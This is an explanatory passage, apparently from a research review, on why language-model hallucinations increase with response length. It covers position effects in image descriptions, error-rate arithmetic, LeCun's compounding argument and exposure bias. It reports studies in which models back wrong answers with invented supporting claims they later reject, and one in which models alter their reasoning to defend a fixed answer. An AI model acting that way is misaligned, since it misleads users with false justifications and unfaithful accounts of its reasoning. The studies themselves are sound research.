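A stronger test would be to change the attention weights directly and measure whether late errors become rarer. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' comparison of remedies. A decoding method designed to keep Llama closer to its source raised the scores of the first four parts but left the last at 0.64. This is only weak evidence against the attention explanation, because the method adjusts next-token probabilities, not attention weights.

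### Objects in image descriptions

Vision-language models take an image as well as text, and they sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied where in a description this happens. They gave each object a position score, taken from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023), equal to its relative position in the description. For example, a chair named at token 60 of an 80-token description scores 0.75.

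Zheng and colleagues tested LLaVA v1.5 7B, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 object categories. In all three models, hallucinated objects tended to appear later than real ones. In a model's descriptions, a randomly chosen hallucinated object has a higher position score than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if hallucination were unrelated to position.

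The same kind of comparison casts doubt on the simplest version of the attention explanation. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention went to the image when it named each object, and used this to try to identify hallucinated objects. The equivalent figures were 64% for MiniGPT-4, 57% for Qwen VL and, slightly worse than guessing, 45% for LLaVA. If late hallucinations occurred because the model had stopped attending to the image, this measure should have worked at least as well as position.

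Where in the image the model attended mattered more. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues examined, the model focused on the relevant region when it named a real object, but its attention was scattered when it named a false one. Hallucinated objects in the same description had attention patterns similar to one another, and a detector that used this similarity reached 76% to 82%. This suggests that late in a description, a model can still attend to the image without locating anything that matches the object it names.

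### Is it length, or having less left to describe?

Zheng and colleagues argue that longer descriptions are more likely to contain hallucinations because of their context (the image, the prompt and the text so far), not because of length itself. A description has to seem complete and stay consistent with the earlier text without repeating it. Once the model has mentioned the objects it recognises, it fills in others that would plausibly be there.

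Two experiments tested this by changing the context. One cropped photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area, which left fewer objects to describe. The other put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked the model for further details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in both experiments.

The prompt experiment is the more convincing of the two. The added sentences described things in the image, so the model had fewer real objects left to mention. In a follow-up, Zheng and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one or two such sentences, using filler to keep every prompt at four sentences. Hallucinations appeared earlier with each added sentence of description. Neither prompt length nor the amount of text the model had already written easily explains this shift. The result looks like a visual counterpart of facts exhaustion, the hypothesis that a model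 states its best-known facts first and must then use less certain ones.

The cropping experiment covered only 50 images, because people had to label the cropped versions again. Its result is also harder to interpret, because cropping may make the remaining objects less recognisable, which could cause errors throughout the description. That alone would make the average hallucination appear earlier, since the average position score is around 0.88 if every false object is in the last quarter of a text and 0.5 if false objects are spread evenly.

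Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five differently worded prompts for the same image. About 70% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. If false objects arose mainly from chance mistakes earlier in the text, they should vary more between descriptions. The repetition suggests that many come from associations with the scene, such as the one between people and a harbour full of boats.

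None of this rules out error propagation, because the added sentences were all true and the experiments therefore don't show whether one false object makes another more likely. The three models are also small and date from 2023. The list of 80 object categories leaves out most of what a description can get wrong, including colours and numbers.

Zhao and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Zhou et al. that longer descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. But Zhou et al. also name position as one of three main factors in object hallucination, because false objects often appear late in the text.

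Both results can hold if the long and short descriptions come from different images. Suppose a model writes 40 words about an empty beach and 120 words about a crowded market, and in both descriptions 10% of the objects named in the first half are false, compared with 30% in the second half. If each half names the same number of objects, the overall share of false objects is 20% for both images, even though errors are more common later in each description. Asking for 120 words about the beach would test something different, because the model would soon run out of real objects to name.

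## How does the number of errors grow with the length of a response?

The number of errors can grow faster than the length of the response. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote about the same subjects at requested lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Only the requested length changed between prompts, so the choice of subjects can't explain differences between short and long responses.

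The subjects were 183 people and 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus. The software always picked the most likely next token rather than sampling, and BAFE checked the claims. Factual precision on the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. On the other topics it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These drops are smaller than BAFE's 11% disagreement with human annotators, and part of them could come from BAFE wrongly rejecting obscure true claims, which are probably more common in longer biographies. The experiment also covered only one model, and a model told to write 500 words about a little-known person can't stop when it runs out of facts. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether running out of facts or the spread of earlier errors explains the decline.

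### Adding up the errors

If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the local error rate at the *i*-th claim, the expected error count of a response with *N* claims is the sum of these rates:

$$E_N = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N$$

The expected number of errors in a response is the sum of the error rates of its claims, even if one error makes another more likely. If every claim has the same error rate *e*, a response with *N* claims has *N* × *e* expected errors, so doubling the number of claims doubles the expected errors. If the rate rises through the response, each new claim adds more expected errors than the average earlier claim, so the expected number of errors grows faster than the length.

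Precision gives only the average error rate, but two averages are enough to work out the rate in the added text. If the average is *a* over the first *N* claims and *b* over all *M* claims of a longer version, the added claims have an error rate of

$$\frac{M b - N a}{M - N}$$

When *b* is higher than *a*, the error rate among the added claims is higher than both, because *b* is an average that includes the more accurate early claims.

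Turning the percentages into counts requires assuming how many claims a text contains. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 34.7 claims in 154.5 words, or 22.5 claims per 100 words. The next table assumes the same density for GPT-4o's biographies.

| Length | Claims | Average error rate | Expected errors | Error rate in the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 22.5 | 5.5% | 1.2 | |
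| 200 words | 45 | 7.8% | 3.5 | 10.1% |
| 500 words | 112.5 | 9.5% | 10.7 | 10.6% |

The longest biographies are five times as long as the shortest but have nearly nine times as many errors. At a constant error rate of 5.5%, they would have had 6.2 errors instead of 10.7. The nearly ninefold increase doesn't depend on the exact number of claims per 100 words, as long as that number is the same at every length. If padding reduced it to 18 in the longest biographies, they would have 8.6 errors, about seven times as many as the shortest. For subjects other than people, the same calculation gives an eightfold rise, from 0.4 errors to 3.5.

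The last column suggests that the error rate roughly doubles after the first 100 words and then stays almost level, so beyond that point the number of errors grows nearly in proportion to length. But three averages are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch, so the "added" claims are not strictly additions, and a longer version can get wrong something that the shorter one also covered. For example, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his term as a chief justice from February 2010. The 200-word version puts his elevation to the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as false.

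### The chance of an error-free response

Suppose first that errors are independent, so that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in any other. The chance that a response has no errors is then a product:

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1 - e_1)(1 - e_2) \cdots (1 - e_N)$$

If each claim is independently correct at the average rate for its length, a 100-word biography has a 0.945<sup>22.5</sup>, or about 28%, chance of containing no errors. The chance is 2.6% at 200 words and 0.905<sup>112.5</sup>, or about 1 in 75,000, at 500 words. Over the same range, precision falls by only four percentage points, from 94.5% to 90.5%.

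The last figure is almost certainly too pessimistic, because errors cluster in biographies of obscure people. Suppose 80% of the 500-word biographies are about well-known people and have an error rate of 2%, while the rest are about obscure people and have an error rate of 39.5%. The average is still 9.5%, but about 10% of the biographies of well-known people would be error-free, which is about one in twelve of all the biographies.

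A small change to the formula makes it exact without assuming independence. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that claim *i* is unsupported when every claim before it is supported. Then

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2) \cdots (1 - h_N)$$

A response stops being error-free at its first error, whatever effect that error has on later claims. Error propagation can therefore greatly increase the number of errors without making error-free responses any rarer.

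### LeCun's argument that long outputs are doomed

A product of this kind is the basis of a well-known argument against language models by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave while at Meta and New York University, he described all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

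$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this chance halves about every 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and about every 700 if *e* is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

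With a constant *e*, the thousandth token is as reliable as the first, and the chance of a perfect answer falls only because a longer answer has more tokens that could be wrong. People often describe this as errors compounding, but in the formula no error makes a later one more likely. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this argument "snowballing errors", which is different from hallucination snowballing.

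### Do all tokens carry the same risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a small share of tokens carries most of the risk. These key tokens include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The others follow from grammar or from what the text has already established, and their error rate approaches zero as context accumulates. With *k* key tokens among *n*, the formula becomes

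$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

How much this helps depends on how *k* grows. The next table is based on an error rate of 1% for key tokens, no errors in other tokens, and nine key tokens in the first 100. That share matches a measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite, in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context.

| Assumption | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
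|---|---|---|---|
| Every token has a 1% error rate | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Key tokens grow in proportion to length | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Key tokens grow with the square root of length | 91% | 75% | 40% |
| Key tokens stop at nine | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect *k* to grow more slowly than the text and perhaps to stop growing. That is plausible for a long argument that rests on a few decisions. It is much less plausible for biographies, where more text usually means more facts, each of which could be wrong. In that case the decay is still exponential, but slower than in LeCun's formula, which treats every token alike. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves illustrate their argument and are not fitted to data.

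They also expect errors to cluster. A wrong choice at a key token can lead the model into a passage that is fluent and consistent with the mistake. Clustering makes error-free responses more common, but it doesn't help a reader who gets one of the bad passages.

### How much error is acceptable?

Many errors are harmless, and a response can still be useful with a few of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by counting an output as acceptable if its distance from a reference output is within a chosen tolerance. The paper still treats compounding errors as a problem.

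Longer responses can pass more often or less often than short ones, depending on how many errors are tolerated. If each claim independently has a 9.5% chance of being unsupported, and a response passes when at least 80% of its claims are supported, a response with 20 claims passes 96% of the time and one with 100 claims passes more than 99.9% of the time. This is because the share of unsupported claims in a longer response is less likely to be far from 9.5%. If no errors are tolerated, the pass rate instead falls from 14% for 20 claims to 0.005% for 100.

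A standard like this may be reasonable for an encyclopedia-style answer. In a proof or a computer program, one wrong step can ruin the result, so the chance that the whole response is free of errors is more relevant.

### Can a model recover from an error?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* (the writer Gwern, according to Arbuzov and colleagues) calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because models can reason in writing before they answer. A model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore rise and then fall within the same text, so it doesn't always increase with length.

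Another commenter defends a version of LeCun's conclusion. The commenter argues that a model's probabilities for each token differ slightly from a person's, and that these differences add up. A long output then becomes unlike anything in the training data, so the model has few examples of how to continue it well. On this view, models should recover easily from grammatical slips, since the internet is full of slips followed by correct text. They should recover less easily from errors in scientific papers, because researchers rarely publish the mistakes they made along the way.

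A third participant objects that unlikely text isn't necessarily false or incoherent, because there are many ways to write a good biography and a model doesn't have to reproduce any particular one. Someone in the thread also suggests that long documents become more modular, with each section depending less on earlier ones.

The argument from self-correction is strong if success means a correct final answer, but weaker for the biographies in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where each claim counts. A reader who stops early will see a false date but not its later correction. Self-correction helps most when the model revises in a draft that the reader doesn't have to rely on, or when correcting an early mistake prevents later ones.

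Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula directly against a model that allows recovery from errors, using the success rates of real systems at different lengths. The systems would include a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and lets the language model try again. Miranda reports no results, and the test wouldn't settle the question for biographies, because no program can check facts about a person's life with the certainty of a proof checker.

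### F1@K, a score that rewards longer responses

Shorter responses have fewer errors but also tell the reader less. Wei and colleagues, who introduced SAFE, combined the two considerations in a score called F1@K. For a response with *S* supported claims out of *N*, the score uses precision and a form of recall:

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

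As in VeriScore, *K* is a target number of supported claims, beyond which recall stays at 1. A response with no supported claims scores zero. The formula takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

Applied to the biographies in the earlier example, it gives the following scores.

| Length | Expected errors | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
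| 200 words | 3.5 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 500 words | 10.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When *K* is 64, the longest biography scores almost twice as high as the shortest, although it has nearly nine times as many errors. When *K* is 20, all three biographies have at least 20 supported claims, so their scores differ only because of precision, and the shortest scores highest.

Adding a claim that is probably wrong can still raise the expected score of a response that hasn't reached the target. Below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*), so one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. The 100-word biography has an F1@64 of 0.49, so even a claim with a 25% chance of being right helps. Above *K*, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

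This makes F1@K useful for comparing how much correct information models give, as long as *K* reflects what readers want, but it is poorly suited to someone who has to find and fix every error.

### Error rates per claim and per response

AI developers sometimes publish error rates for both claims and whole responses in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card charts both rates for ChatGPT traffic, as measured by a grading model with web access. The claim rate includes minor errors, but the response rate counts only major ones.

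The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that every response has the average number of claims and, for the final column, that errors are independent.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response | Responses with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
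| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 | 66% |

A response with seven or eight claims has seven or eight chances to contain an error, so the share of responses with an error should be several times the share of claims that are wrong. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, the two published rates are nearly equal, probably largely because the response rate counts only major errors. If all of the model's errors were major, the 4.8% of responses with a major error would have to contain about seven errors each, and an average response has only seven or eight claims. Errors clustering in the same responses may also contribute, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

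The grader adds further uncertainty. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they assessed. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the reviewers did.

A rate per response also applies only to responses of similar length. If gpt-5-thinking made major errors independently and at the same rate per claim in a text with 112 claims, about as many as in the 500-word biography, the chance of at least one would rise from 4.8% to about 52%. The real figure would be lower if errors cluster and higher if the error rate per claim rises through the text.

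A later card appears to show a wider gap between the per-claim and per-response error rates. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. If both figures are right, the average response must contain at least seven claims, however the errors cluster, because the share of responses with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per response.

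The same report lists errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 7.3% of its responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the original card. The rate per claim is much lower but the rate per response is higher, which suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grading or the way it counts claims. Comparing figures from the two cards therefore can't show how much the models improved.

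## How was it shown that models justify their own early errors?

Zhang and colleagues looked for snowballing with yes-or-no questions that models often get wrong. When a model supported a wrong answer with a false claim, they asked it about that claim in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims.

The 2023 version of the study covered GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (labeled "ChatGPT" in the paper). A longer version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, added Llama 2 70B and several more tests.

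### Three sets of 500 questions

All the questions in a set have the same correct answer. A model that gets one wrong can therefore justify its answer only with a specific false claim, which is easy to check.

| Set | Question | Correct answer | Expected false support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primality | Is this number (between 1,000 and 20,000) prime? | Always yes | Factors that don't produce the number |
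| Senators | Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | Always no | A senator who didn't do both |
| Flights | Does a series of the listed flights connect these two cities? | Always no | A flight that isn't on the list |

For the senator questions, Zhang and colleagues paired US states with twelve well-known colleges and removed by hand the pairs that matched a real senator. Each flight question listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The network always had the same shape, and only the letters naming the cities changed.

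The prompts contained no worked examples and no instruction to reason. GPT-3.5 extracted the claimed factors or the senator's name from each wrong answer, and a manual check of 30 examples found no extraction errors. Flights were extracted by hand. In the new session, the model was asked whether the number was divisible by each claimed factor, whether the senator had represented the state and attended the college, or whether the flight was valid. The flight prompts repeated the full list of flights.

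### Why the first word is often wrong

The questions lead models to answer before they explain. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's.

Language models of this kind, called transformers, pass the input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so they can do only a limited amount of computation before that first token. Checking by hand whether 9677 is prime means trying up to 25 prime divisors. Writing out the divisions lets a model use earlier results in later steps, but a model that opens with "No" has answered before writing any of them.

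Zhang and colleagues support this with a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal, which implies that transformers can't test primality or trace routes through a network in a single step. The result depends on unproven conjectures about computational complexity and applies only to problems above a certain size, so the flight questions may be too small for it. In the published example, the question is whether a traveller can get from city B to city E. The only flight into E comes from H, the only flight into H comes from N, and no flight goes to N, so three look-ups are enough to answer it. The result doesn't cover the senator questions, because they depend on searching memory.

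The experiment works even if the theory is wrong, as long as models open with the wrong word often enough for researchers to study their explanations.

### The 9677 example

Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677, so the false factorisation counts as a snowballed claim.

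In another example, GPT-4 claimed that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a new session, it correctly said that Hale had represented New Hampshire but had attended Bowdoin.

### How often models rejected their own claims

The next table gives the results for the original prompts. The lower three rows show the share of a model's wrong answers for which it rejected its own supporting claim.

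| | Primality | Senators | Flights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 60.1% |
| Wrong answers, GPT-4 | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers, Llama 2 70B | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 66.7% |
| Claims rejected, GPT-3.5 | 36.9% | 68.6% | 96.6% | 67.4% |
| Claims rejected, GPT-4 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 94.3% | 87.0% |
| Claims rejected, Llama 2 70B | 86.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 93.7% |

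Average accuracy was therefore 39.9% for GPT-3.5, 16.6% for GPT-4 and 33.3% for Llama.

GPT-3.5 averaged 67%, but its results differed widely between the sets. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights but accepted most of its false factors, so poor arithmetic could explain many of its primality errors. The flight questions give the clearest evidence of snowballing, because the prompt contains all the information needed to answer them and all three models rejected at least 94% of the flights they had invented.

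The ICML version also reports a rerun on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions available in March 2024. GPT-3.5 answered 88.6% of the questions wrongly and rejected 90.7% of its supporting claims, while GPT-4 answered 75.9% wrongly and rejected 93.4%. GPT-3.5's rejection rate may be too low, because the paper lists 371 wrong answers on senators in one table and 471 in another. If 371 is correct, its average rejection rate would be about 98%.

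### Reasoning first: fewer errors, but most still snowball

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, a standard way to make a model reason before it answers. The next table shows their total counts over all 1,500 questions.

| Model and prompt | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a snowballed claim | Share that snowballed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 902 | 619 | 69% |
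| GPT-3.5, step by step | 141 | 123 | 87% |
| GPT-4, original | 1,251 | 1,086 | 87% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 58 | 55 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B, original | 1,000 | 946 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 1,003 | 937 | 93% |

For GPT-4, the prompt cut the number of snowballed answers from 1,086 (72% of all questions) to 55 (under 4%), even though the share of wrong answers that snowballed went up. The 2023 version warns that this share is still 95%, but there were only 58 wrong answers, so a user would care more about the drop in the total.

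The published average for GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompting is 44%, about half the figure in the table. This average weights each question set equally, so two primality errors, neither of which snowballed, count as much as 139 flight errors.

Llama didn't benefit. It made fewer errors on senators and flights, but its primality errors rose from 248 to 367.

The prompt also worked less well when one question combined three smaller ones, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-4 got 57% of these combined questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60% wrong. Having three chances to make a mistake explains only part of the higher error rate. If GPT-4's 7.4% error rate on single primes had applied independently to each number, it would have got about 21% of the combined primality questions wrong, but it got 70% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had often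 gone back to committing to an answer too early.

Some of the composite questions are flawed. A question about which of three states have had senators who went to Princeton suggests that at least one has, but the correct answer is none. The paper's sample primality question is supposed to contain only primes but includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. If the question set has similar mistakes, some correct answers may have counted as errors.

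### Changing how the software picks tokens

The main tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A higher temperature could sometimes replace a wrong first word with the right one, but it made little difference. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.9, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 81.7%, and the share of claims it rejected fell from 87.0% to 84.9%.

Beam search keeps several partial responses at once and continues the ones with the highest overall probability. A response with the right first word could therefore overtake one with the wrong word as the model writes the explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested beam search with ten partial responses on Llama, since OpenAI's interface didn't support it. The average error rate stayed at 66.7%. Errors fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on the primality questions but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on the senator questions.

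Llama still rejected about 90% of its supporting claims under beam search. The figure is approximate because the paper's two tables give different counts of the flight questions Llama got wrong (459 and 495).

### Could a fixed answer explain the low accuracy?

GPT-4's 16.6% accuracy is well below the 50% that random guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. A score this low is possible because every question in a set has the same correct answer. A model that tends to answer "No" to primality questions will do very badly on primes, although it would do well on numbers that aren't prime.

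*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composites to the same 500 primes. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy was 59.6% for the March 2023 version and 51.0% for the June version, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of the bias toward "No". In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was right on 25.2% of the primes. If the March version did equally well on the primes in the mixed set, it must have been right on about 94% of the composites to average 59.6%. It would then have answered "No" for three-quarters of the primes and nearly all of the composites, so it would have been mostly answering "No" out of habit, with a slight ability to tell primes from composites.

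A model's default answer can also reverse between versions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the 500 primes fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test on 500 composites without small factors, which showed that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Both comparisons used prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly answered without it. Chen and colleagues found that its responses to these prompts averaged only 3.9 characters.

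The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at these problems than GPT-3.5. The evidence for snowballing is less affected, because it concerns what a model writes after a wrong answer, whatever caused that answer. Even if GPT-4 called 9677 composite out of a habit of saying "No", that habit wouldn't explain why it then gave 13 × 745 as a factorization.

Models sometimes reach the right conclusion after opening with a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that the March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, and sometimes went on to conclude correctly that the number it was asked about was prime. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 also corrected itself in very few cases.

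### Does a "No" in the new session show knowledge?

The follow-up questions have a similar weakness. They ask the model to check a claim that is always false, so the correct answer is always "No", and a model that answered "No" every time would appear to recognise all of its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues report only how often models reject false claims, which doesn't show whether the models can tell false claims from true ones. Suppose a model rejects 92% of false factors. If it also rejects 90% of true factors, it can barely tell the two apart, but if it rejects only 5% of true factors, it clearly can. A proper control would also ask about true factors, flights that are on the list, and colleges that the senators did attend.

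The models didn't always answer no. GPT-3.5 accepted 63% of its false factors, and GPT-4 accepted about a quarter of its false claims about senators. In one case, GPT-4 confirmed in the new session that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth, which he never did. The models could still have been biased towards answering no.

The senator questions contain a partial control, because the named senator often did represent the state. In the published examples, GPT-4 correctly confirmed that both Hale and Smith had represented the states in question. The paper has no overall figures for how often models confirmed true claims.

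The ICML version also tests for snowballing in another model, with other ways of picking tokens, and on harder questions. None of these added tests mixes questions with different correct answers or systematically checks true claims, so both weaknesses remain.

Training data provides some indirect evidence that the knowledge was available. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked at senators whose colleges Llama models had got wrong. They often found the correct college in C4, a large collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the models' training data. This makes missing information a less likely cause of the errors, although a model can't necessarily recall everything in its training data.

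### Have newer models been tested?

Ravichander and colleagues reused all three question sets to test 14 models from 2023 and 2024, prompting them to answer before giving a justification. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of the questions it answered and Llama 3 70B on 87%. RedPajama 3B, a much smaller model, was wrong on only 39%, which again suggests that these scores partly reflect answer habits. The researchers didn't have the models check their own supporting claims, so they repeated only the first half of the original experiment.

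It also includes 1,014 counting questions, such as how many planets have names starting with M, where the model must give a number and then list the items. The correct number varies, so always giving the same answer can't explain the errors. GPT-4's hallucination score, the average share of incorrect items in its responses, was 63%. GPT-4 may have committed to numbers that were too high and then filled the lists with false items, but the score doesn't show whether that happened.

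Nobody appears to have published the full experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The most similar study of recent systems is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which tested 15 frontier models, including some that reason before answering. It used pairs of questions with the items swapped, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Unless the rivers are equally long, the answer to exactly one question is yes, so a model that habitually says "No" contradicts itself. The models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and changed their arguments to support it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites rates of 7% to 13% for this behaviour in production models.

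The justification can come before the wrong answer is written, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The paper suggests that a model may settle on a conclusion early and build an argument for it. If so, asking for the reasoning first may not always prevent a model from defending a wrong answer. But the paired questions don't show whether the model would reject its false arguments in a new session, so they can't identify snowballed claims.

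### Does snowballing move into the reasoning?

At least in older models, an error in the middle of step-by-step reasoning can lead to further false claims, as a wrong "Yes" at the start of an answer can. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 wrote that a traveller in city E had three options, when there were only two, and made up a flight to city C as the third. In a new session, it correctly identified that flight as nonexistent.

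Newer reasoning models write much longer drafts, and their errors can spread in similar ways. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to solve competition mathematics problems. Errors often appeared early and grew through steps that made sense locally. The model could sometimes still reach the right answer when it continued again from the same point. The study counted a step as invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer, so it left out mistakes that the model later fixed. The model is also very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters.

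*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) is closer to the flight questions. It tested o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and other models on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. The models sometimes invented connections that weren't in the prompt. To test whether these caused wrong answers, the study included problems that were solvable as written but impossible if the model added a particular false connection. Here the invented detail would lead to the wrong answer, whereas in the flight experiment the model gives the wrong answer first and then invents a flight to support it.

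*PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models reason when the prompt contains a false statement. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with a true statement, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. The models successfully corrected the false statements relatively rarely. But these statements came from the benchmark, not from the models' own earlier text, and GPT-5.2's responses averaged only about 45 tokens. The gap would also overstate the harm from false statements if the true ones helped the models.

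To detect snowballing in a reasoning model, researchers could take a false claim that supports an earlier error in the model's draft and ask the model about that claim in a new session. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that repetition alone isn't enough, so they would also need to show that the claim depends on the error. They would need to check that the model had reasoned at all, because in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 8B left its reasoning section empty on 78% of the problems in one mathematics competition when the prompt told it to answer directly.

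## Why does a model build on its error instead of retracting it?

Once a false claim is in the context, text that agrees with it is usually more likely to come next than text that retracts it. Mistakes in the context can also make a model more error-prone on later steps that don't depend on them. Experiments on small models suggest that models also build on errors because, while they are writing, their internal state often marks a wrong answer as true, even if they reject the same answer when asked separately.

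### Retractions are rare in published text

Most writers correct their mistakes before they publish, so the text a language model learns from seldom shows a mistake followed by a retraction. After falsely claiming that Ilse Varga studied in Vienna, a model is therefore more likely to name a Viennese professor than to correct itself.

If this explanation is right, even a model that predicted human writing perfectly could still snowball. It would tend to add details that fit a false opening, because a human text with that opening would usually do the same.

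The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Nobody appears to have measured how often writers withdraw a claim in training text, and retractions are probably more common in forum threads and interview transcripts than in encyclopedias. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suggest that the tendency to write the likeliest continuation lets a model pick up a task from correct examples in its prompt, but also leads it to continue a record of its own mistakes.

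### Exposure bias

During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the human-written tokens before it, but in use it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is one reason a long output might drift away from anything in the training data and accumulate further errors.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed this as a case of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. A car that learns to steer from a careful driver has few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. If *ε* is the average error per step in situations the expert would produce, and *T* is the number of steps, the total error *R* lies between two bounds:

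$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

At the lower bound, the model does no worse when continuing its own text than when continuing human text, so total error grows in proportion to length. At the upper bound, every error makes all later steps worse, so total error grows with the square of length.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance per token of starting a run of errors. If the run never ends, the model will write on average about 4.9 wrong tokens in a text of 100 tokens and 18.8 in a text of 200, nearly four times as many. If the model recovers after three wrong tokens on average, the figures are about 0.3 and 0.6, so doubling the length only doubles the errors.

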